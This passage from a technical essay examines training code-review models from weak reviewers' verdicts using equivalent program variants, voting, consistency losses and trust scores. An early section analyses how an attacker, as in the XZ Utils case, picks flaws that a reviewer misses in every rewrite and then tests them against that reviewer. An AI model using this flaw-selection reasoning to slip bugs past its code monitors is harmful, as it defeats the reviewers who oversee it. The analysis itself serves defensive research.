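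A reviewer could have read any number of equivalent versions of the library's C code without seeing the back door. As with the invisible characters in the Trojan Source attacks, a reviewer can be right about the text on the screen and wrong about the program that runs. Rewriting the C code would not have removed the back door, because the script would have added the same harmful code to the rewritten library. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line. Freund found the attack through its effect on running time, an effect that comparing the library's results would not have revealed.

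### How an attacker selects flaws

An attacker picks a flaw because the reviewer misses it. If the attacker also expects the code to be rewritten, they would naturally pick a flaw that the reviewer misses in every version. Honest programmers don't choose their bugs, although those bugs are not a perfectly random sample, because programmers may overlook the same things as the reviewer.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 possible flaws, each of which gives a large variant family. The reviewer wrongly accepts 40% of the versions in 900 of these families and every version in the other 100. The attacker tries random versions of each flaw on the reviewer, or on a good imitation of it, and drops the flaw as soon as a version is rejected. A flaw from one of the 900 families survives three trials with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, while the other 100 flaws always survive.

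| Versions tried per flaw | Flaws left from mixed families | Flaws left from uniformly misjudged families | Reviewer's error on a new version | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 46% | 10% |
| 1 | 360 | 100 | 53% | 22% |
| 3 | 58 | 100 | 78% | 63% |
| 5 | 9 | 100 | 95% | 92% |

The student in the last column follows the majority verdict in each family. It is right about every mixed family, because the reviewer rejects 60% of the versions, and wrong about every uniformly misjudged one. Without selection, nine-tenths of the families are mixed, and the student's error is far below the reviewer's. After five trials, more than nine-tenths are uniformly misjudged, and the student is hardly better than the reviewer. In general, if a share u of the families is uniformly misjudged at the start, and the reviewer accepts a share m of the versions in every other family, then after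 k trials the uniformly misjudged share is

u / [u + (1 − u)mᵏ].

One trial is enough to raise the reviewer's error above one half, so Lang and colleagues' theorem no longer applies to these incorrect programs as a whole.

The Underhanded C Contest openly made a similar selection in its rules, which gave extra points to errors that still looked harmless under syntax colouring. Every contestant could anticipate this change of presentation and test it before submitting.

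### Two constraints on the attacker

The example makes the attacker's task too easy because it counts every flaw the reviewer misses as a success. A useful flaw must also do the intended harm at a time the attacker can choose, and rarely by accident. Craver rejected most of the NaN entries because they assumed the host country could tamper with the input, divided without an obvious check for zero, or relied on contrived conditions. If only one in twenty of the 100 uniformly missed flaws were useful, the attacker would have five useful flaws from 1,000 ideas.

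The two constraints can also conflict, because a flaw that works reliably may need more code, which gives the reviewer more to notice. Checkoway and colleagues make this point about hidden access to encrypted data. Juniper's intruder had to change little more than one number because Dual EC was already in place. They argue that in a program without such a mechanism, an attacker would generally have to make a series of extremely invasive changes, which would increase the risk of detection.

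Rewrites that the attacker has not anticipated add to this risk. Suppose a flaw stays hidden in every rewrite the attacker tried, but each of five others has an independent 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An attacker who has spent years gaining a project's trust may not want to take that chance, since one discovery can end the operation, as it did with XZ Utils. Wheeler predicts that reviewers will notice many other attacks once simple countermeasures have blocked the easy tricks, but a few of the vote-counting programs in Wheeler's study still looked normal even with the countermeasures.

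The 41% applies only to flaws that some rewrite could expose. A constant like Q has zero chance of being exposed, however many rewrites the defender keeps secret, and so does harmful code in a test file if the tool rewrites only the source. Secret rewrites may therefore push a determined attacker towards such flaws. Defending against them requires finding out where constants came from, asking specialists about the mathematics, and checking that the released software matches the code that people reviewed.

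## Training and testing with equivalent variants

A team that reviews ordinary code can still gain something from several equivalent versions of each program, because honest programmers do not test their bugs against the reviewer before submitting code. The team can use these versions when it collects verdicts, trains the student, and decides which verdicts to trust.

### Voting over several versions

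To vote, a team generates several equivalent versions of a program and has the reviewer judge each one against the specification in a separate session. The most common verdict becomes the program's label. A student that already judges equivalent versions alike would follow the majority anyway, so voting mainly helps students that would otherwise copy the reviewer's contradictory verdicts.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, tried this with two models trained to detect vulnerable functions. They combined each model's predictions on the original and rewritten functions in three ways, none of which raised accuracy. The models may have misclassified most versions of a function in the same way, or combining the predictions may have introduced as many errors as it corrected. Overall accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right.

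Hort and colleagues found 94 supposedly semantics-preserving transformations in 28 publications and implemented 39 of them, from four publications that shared their code. They read up to 20 rewritten functions for each transformation and found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did. A team that used such a collection without checking it would be combining a reviewer's votes on programs that behave differently.

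An earlier method, in *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (2021), adds a model's prediction on the original program to its average prediction on three rewritten copies. The original therefore counts as much as the three copies together, which limits both the damage from a bad rewrite and the copies' ability to correct a wrong prediction on the original.

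People often justify voting by saying that wrong reasoning takes many forms while right reasoning tends to reach the same answer, as *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) explains. Voting helps when a model writes programs, because faulty programs can fail in different ways. It helps much less with verdicts on whether code is correct, because all mistaken reviews give the same wrong verdict. Even when a model writes programs, one mistake can be more common than the correct solution. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), GPT-4o solved one contest problem correctly in 7% of attempts and produced the same wrong behaviour in 23%.

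A team can also change the voting rule. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) recommends that a jury of models accept code only if every member accepts it, because a false acceptance costs more than a false rejection that a person can look at again. The same rule works for variants. Suppose a reviewer accepts 40% of the versions of each buggy program and 80% of the versions of each correct one:

| Rule | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
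|---|---|---|
| one verdict | 40% | 20% |
| majority of three versions | 35% | 10% |
| all three versions must pass | 6% | 49% |

If the reviewer misjudges every version of a buggy program, the program passes under all three rules.

Votes over more varied views of a program have done slightly better. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) trained one model on a function's text, another on its syntax tree, and a third on a graph of the order in which its parts can run. A majority vote raised accuracy from 73% to 75%. Flagging a function whenever the text model or both of the other models flagged it gained about 5%. But the gain may come from differences between the three separately trained models rather than from the different views.

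### Training the student to answer alike

Instead of combining the verdicts beforehand, a team can give them all to the student and penalise it for treating equivalent programs differently. This penalty is called a consistency loss. Let vᵢ be the reviewer's verdict on version i of a program (1 for "correct", 0 for "incorrect"), let sᵢ be the student's score for that version, and let n be the number of versions. One simple training objective for the family is

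loss = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − vᵢ)² + λ × (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)².

The first term pulls each score towards the reviewer's verdict, and the second pulls the scores towards one another. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the student can choose each score freely, a little algebra gives the best choice:

sᵢ = v̄ + (vᵢ − v̄)/(1 + 2λ),

where v̄ is the share of versions that the reviewer accepts. Suppose the reviewer rejects three versions of a buggy program and wrongly accepts the fourth, so that v̄ is 0.25:

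| λ | Score for the accepted version | Score for each rejected version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Without a penalty, the student copies the mistake. Once λ exceeds 1, the score for the fourth version falls below one half and the student rejects it too. With the temperature function, where only the rejected version has the right verdict, the same penalty pushes that version's score above one half. The student then accepts it, and all four verdicts are wrong. The scores of a real network can't be set independently, but the penalty pushes them the same way as in these examples.

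If the reviewer would misjudge every version in a family the same way, a student that copies the reviewer has zero loss on that family for any λ. The penalty can even do harm, because it pulls the student towards the same wrong answer on versions that nobody has reviewed.

To check the training, a team can measure how often the student gives conflicting verdicts on variants in the same new family. This measures average-case robustness, as Lang and colleagues define it, and requires no true labels.

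A low rate of disagreement isn't enough, though, because a student that accepts everything also gives equivalent variants the same verdict. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* introduces CETBench, a benchmark in which pairs of identical programs are altered and models are asked whether the two still behave alike. Some alterations are harmless and others break the program. DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, answered "equivalent" for 99.5% of the harmlessly altered pairs and for all of the broken pairs. Harmless rewriting rarely changed its answer because it also failed to detect the bugs.

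The researchers then trained the model further on an equal mixture of altered and unaltered pairs. Afterwards it recognised 89% of the broken pairs and still recognised 91% of the harmless ones. To do the same for a student that judges correctness, the team would include near misses in its training, such as the temperature function with `i = 1` and with `i = 0`, for which the student must give different answers. But the team needs true labels for those pairs, which a weak reviewer may not be able to provide.

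Training a model on the wrong contrast can make it look better than it is. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five language models to detect vulnerable code. The models that learned from vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones scored well on similar data, but they often flagged functions whose vulnerabilities had already been fixed. They also did worse when the code was rewritten in equivalent forms. Training on written explanations as well as verdicts reduced both problems, but the models then missed more real vulnerabilities.

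Other methods make a model consistent before any training on verdicts. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) continues a model's general training with rewritten programs, so that versions of one program get similar internal representations. This made models less sensitive to rewriting when sorting programs by type or finding duplicates. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (2023) builds consistency into the network's structure, so that reordering independent instructions cannot change its answer. This guarantee needs no training penalty, but it covers only reordering, so renaming a variable could still change the answer.

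### One standard form before review

A team can also convert every program to a standard form and show the reviewer only that form. The simplest converter reads a program into a syntax tree, which records its structure without its layout, and prints it again in a fixed style. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) did this to 420 short Python programs, which removed all differences in formatting and comments. Two turned out to be duplicates of others.

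Printing a program from its syntax tree leaves names, loops and statement order unchanged. Removing differences in these takes more rules or a language model. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) proposes instructing a model to undo an attacker's rewrites before starting its task. The method assumes the defender knows which kinds of rewrite the attacker can use and has some examples of them.

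A model that tidies up a program might also fix a bug in it. If it changes `range(1, len(readings))` to the more familiar `range(len(readings))`, the reviewer will rightly accept the result, and the team will label the original "correct" even though it still has the bug. The tidied program therefore needs the same equivalence check as any other variant.

As with the scattered reviewer, converting programs to one form removes the contradictions that a consistent student could have learned from, and whether the remaining verdict is right depends on the form the team chose. The reviewer would catch the bug in the temperature function if the function were converted to a while loop, but would miss it in a for loop. If the reviewer misjudges every variant of a program, the verdict is wrong whichever form the team uses. The team could choose a form by trying each one on correct and incorrect programs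 with known labels, or it could keep two contrasting forms and collect a verdict on each.

### Dropping the labels that versions dispute

If a reviewer accepts one version of a program and rejects another, the team might leave that program out of training or give it less weight. The weight could be |2a − 1|, where a is the share of versions the reviewer accepts. This is 1 when the reviewer gives every version the same verdict, 0.2 for a three-to-two split, and 0 for a tie.

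*Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter in translating programs between languages. A model writes summaries and test cases for the source program, and the system compares them with one another and with equivalent versions of the program, then discards any that are inconsistent. The whole system produced up to 2.22 times as many successful translations as plain instructions, but this figure includes the benefit of the summaries and tests as well as the filter.

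For a reviewer's verdicts, filtering has a drawback. Suppose a team has 1,000 buggy programs. The reviewer rejects every version of 600, accepts every version of 100, and accepts 40% of the versions of the other 300. The team collects verdicts on five versions of each program:

| Labels used for training | Programs kept | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| one verdict per program | 1,000 | 220 (22%) |
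| majority of five | 1,000 | 195 (19.5%) |
| unanimous families only | 726 | 103 (14%) |

With five verdicts, the filter gives the cleanest labels. But as the number of verdicts grows, the majority verdict becomes right about all 300 mixed families, and its error falls to 10%. The filter's error stays at about 14% because it discards those families, from which a consistent student could have learned most, and keeps the 100 uniformly misjudged ones at full weight.

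Learned trust is an alternative that doesn't depend on disagreement. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer is correct, using the model's internal activations at the end of the answer. The network needs training examples with known correct answers, but these can come from a different dataset of the same kind. It then scores the weak model's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

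The researchers used multiple-choice questions about general knowledge to compare several ways of choosing the same number of training examples. The table shows the accuracy of the largest student in each of two model families.

| Training examples | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| random weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| labels on which two weak models agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
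| labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| true labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Agreement between two models helped one student a little but not the other. With trust scores, both students did about as well as with true labels. In chess, about 95% of the moves the method kept were correct, even though the weak model solved only 7% of the puzzles overall.

A trust function could in principle lower the weight of a family whose variants are all misjudged in the same way, which a filter based on disagreement can't do. This is because a reviewer's internal state might differ between sound and unsound verdicts even when the verdicts are the same. Nobody knows whether this would work for subtle bugs. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics and chess, but not code, and their trust functions were less reliable when applied to a different kind of task. The method also tended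 to select easier chess puzzles, and it can't be applied to human reviewers.

The same paper shows how to set the cut-off. Take a small set of examples with true labels, and let r be the share of wrong labels among the n examples that score above a proposed cut-off. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of wrong labels is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

A team needs about 600 examples above the cut-off to show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the retained labels are wrong, when 5% are wrong in the sample. For programs, it would have to count each family of equivalent versions as one example, because versions of the same program are not independent. In their demonstration, the researchers could keep only 16% of the data with a 10% limit on wrong labels.

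### How consistent strong models are now

All these methods need less help from the team if the student already recognises equivalent programs. SCRBench tests whether models can do this. Saghatchian and colleagues made one to five small changes to short Python programs and asked five models whether each new program behaved like the original. When it didn't, they also asked which change was responsible. The models received one worked example and reasoned step by step.

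| Model | Recognised whether programs were equivalent | Identified the change that altered behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 61.1% |

GPT-4.1-nano called nearly everything different, and recognised only 12% of the equivalent pairs.

Without the worked example, Qwen3 scored 99.6% when it reasoned step by step before answering and 88.0% when it answered immediately. The accuracy of its immediate answers fell from 98% after one change to 79% after five. A team that trains a student to give immediate verdicts on code may therefore get a much less consistent student than the best score suggests.

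The programs are short, the changes are simple, and the equivalent pairs have only passed tests. Recognising two programs as equivalent when they appear together is also easier than giving them the same verdict when they appear separately, because a model can compare the two texts line by line without working out what either does.

CETBench reports weaker results for GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. It recognised 90.5% of the harmlessly altered copies of a program as equivalent, compared with 97.0% for the older GPT-4o. When the pair began as two different correct solutions to one problem, GPT-5.1 recognised only 54.8% as equivalent. It may have been right to reject some of these pairs, because the benchmark labels them by running tests, and Kachroo and colleagues found that more than half of the similar pairs in EquiBench behaved differently on some input. Only the result on altered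 copies concerns variant families.

Training can improve this skill even in small models. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, Poon and Miceli Barone (2026) set two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model against each other. One copy rewrites a Haskell program and must supply either a proof that the new version is equivalent or an input on which the two differ. A proof checker verifies the proof, or a test run confirms the difference. The other copy is given only the two programs and must decide whether they are equivalent. The researchers then train the first copy mainly on the pairs that the second misjudged, and the second on its own correct answers.

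The judging copy gained up to 13.3 percentage points on parts of EquiBench, although wrong labels in that benchmark make the size of the gain uncertain. Proofs were the limiting factor, because the first copy usually produced fewer than ten valid proofs of equivalence in each round, compared with hundreds of confirmed differences. Even so, the judging copy learned more about equivalence from a mixture of both kinds of example than from roughly twice as many examples of differences alone.

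The improvement did not carry over to finding bugs in C. On a set of functions with and without security flaws, accuracy went from 48.8% to 50.5%, no better than guessing, and the share of flawed functions that the model caught fell from 51% to 42%. Haskell programs do not manage memory by hand, so the training had taught the model little about such flaws. Training that helps a model recognize equivalent programs may therefore not help it recognize incorrect ones.

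### An experiment that would join the pieces

A full test of pseudolabel correction through rewriting would combine several steps, many of which researchers have already carried out separately. Hort and colleagues took a vote across variants but did not train a student model on the verdicts. Daxerer and colleagues gave each version to a model twice, but told the model that there was a fault to find. Wen and colleagues trained strong models on weak reviewers' verdicts about code, but did not use families of equivalent programs.

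The sample of programs should include buggy programs and their repaired versions, with separate groups for misread code, missing code and misunderstood requirements. The repaired programs are needed because a rewrite can make a reviewer stricter without making it more accurate. In *LLMxCPG* (2025), rewriting the functions in one collection made a detector catch more of the vulnerable ones, but a larger share of its warnings were false. All versions of a program and its repair must go into the same set, either training or test.

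*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) implements 11 common transformations and uses a language model to check that the results look no less natural than the original code. The team should also check that each variant behaves like the original. Saghatchian and colleagues keep a variant only if it passes all the original program's tests, but this would reject every equivalent variant of a buggy program that fails some of them. For buggy programs, the team should instead require each variant to produce the same outputs as the original, including the wrong ones.

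**Collect repeated verdicts.** The reviewer judges each version several times in fresh sessions. Let wᵢ be the share of wrong verdicts on version i in r runs. Then

variation due to rewriting = variance of the wᵢ − average of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)/(r − 1).

If the reviewer accepts every version of a buggy program 60% of the time, and each version is run five times, the share of runs that accept will have a variance of about 0.05 across versions by chance alone. The correction removes this variance on average, so the remaining variance attributed to rewriting averages zero.

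Plotting the share of wrong verdicts in each family shows how many families fall on each side of one half, where the majority verdict changes, and how many appear to be uniformly misjudged. Confirming that a family is uniformly misjudged takes many versions. If a reviewer misjudges all ten of ten randomly chosen versions, it might still judge up to 26% of the family correctly, at 95% confidence. After 60 wrong verdicts on 60 versions, that limit falls to 5%. Repeating the verdicts on the same ten versions would not lower the 26% limit.

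**Estimate the expansion, c.** Lang and colleagues' procedure begins with a search: for each wrongly judged program, find a neighbour that the reviewer judges correctly. The team then trains a student on a random part of the data and finds the set U of well-labelled programs on which the student is both right and robust. The estimate for that student is

(share of wrongly judged programs whose chosen neighbour is in U) / (share of well-labelled programs in U).

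The team repeats this with other random parts of the data and keeps the lowest value. Suppose the reviewer wrongly accepts 200 programs, and for 80 of them the search finds no version that the reviewer rejects. The numerator is then at most 0.6, so if U contains 90% of the well-labelled programs, the estimate cannot exceed 0.67. A poor search makes the estimate of c too low, while training only a few students can make it too high, because it's possible that none of them produces the worst set.

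**Train the students and compare them.** The number of verdicts should be equal in every group that uses the weak reviewer, or a gain might only reflect extra work by the reviewer:

| What the reviewer judges | What the student trains on |
|---|---|
| 10,000 different programs, once each | those verdicts |
| 1,000 programs, ten times each, without rewriting | those verdicts |
| 1,000 programs, ten times each, without rewriting | ten variants of each program, all with its majority verdict |
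| ten variants of each of 1,000 programs, once each | those verdicts |
| ten variants of each of 1,000 programs, once each | those verdicts, with a consistency penalty |
| nothing | true labels for the 1,000 programs and their variants |

The most informative comparison is between repeated verdicts on unchanged programs and single verdicts on variants. Both can give the student contradictory labels, but only the variants can reveal a bug that the original wording hides. The group in which a majority verdict is copied onto the variants controls for the benefit of seeing more code. The group with 10,000 different programs tests whether the reviewer's time would be better spent on new programs, which could teach the student about the same bug in unrelated families.

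The team would then report each student's false acceptances and false rejections separately, on new programs and for each type of bug. If the theory is right, the students should improve more on mistakes that come from misreading code than on those that come from misunderstanding requirements, because the reviewer's verdicts are unlikely to vary much across equivalent variants when it misunderstands the requirements.

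### Tests, proofs and running the program

When the reviewer misjudges every variant in a family, the team needs evidence that does not come from reading the code. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared ways to choose among several programs that a model had written for one task. Methods that ran the programs on generated inputs and compared their behaviour beat a majority vote on output patterns by at least 18 percentage points in all 18 set-ups. The rule for combining the results of those runs hardly mattered. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025), judges that could run the code also did better than judges that could only read it.

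If any version of the temperature function fails a single test of specification A, that version and every equivalent one are incorrect, including the thousands that a reviewer might have accepted. Likewise, a proof that one version meets its specification applies to every equivalent version. Exact equivalence is more useful here than in voting, because a test or proof has established the label that is applied to all the versions.

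The test still needs the right expected answer, which has to come from the specification or from someone who knows the rule. A reviewer who misremembers specification C will write a test that the faulty program passes.
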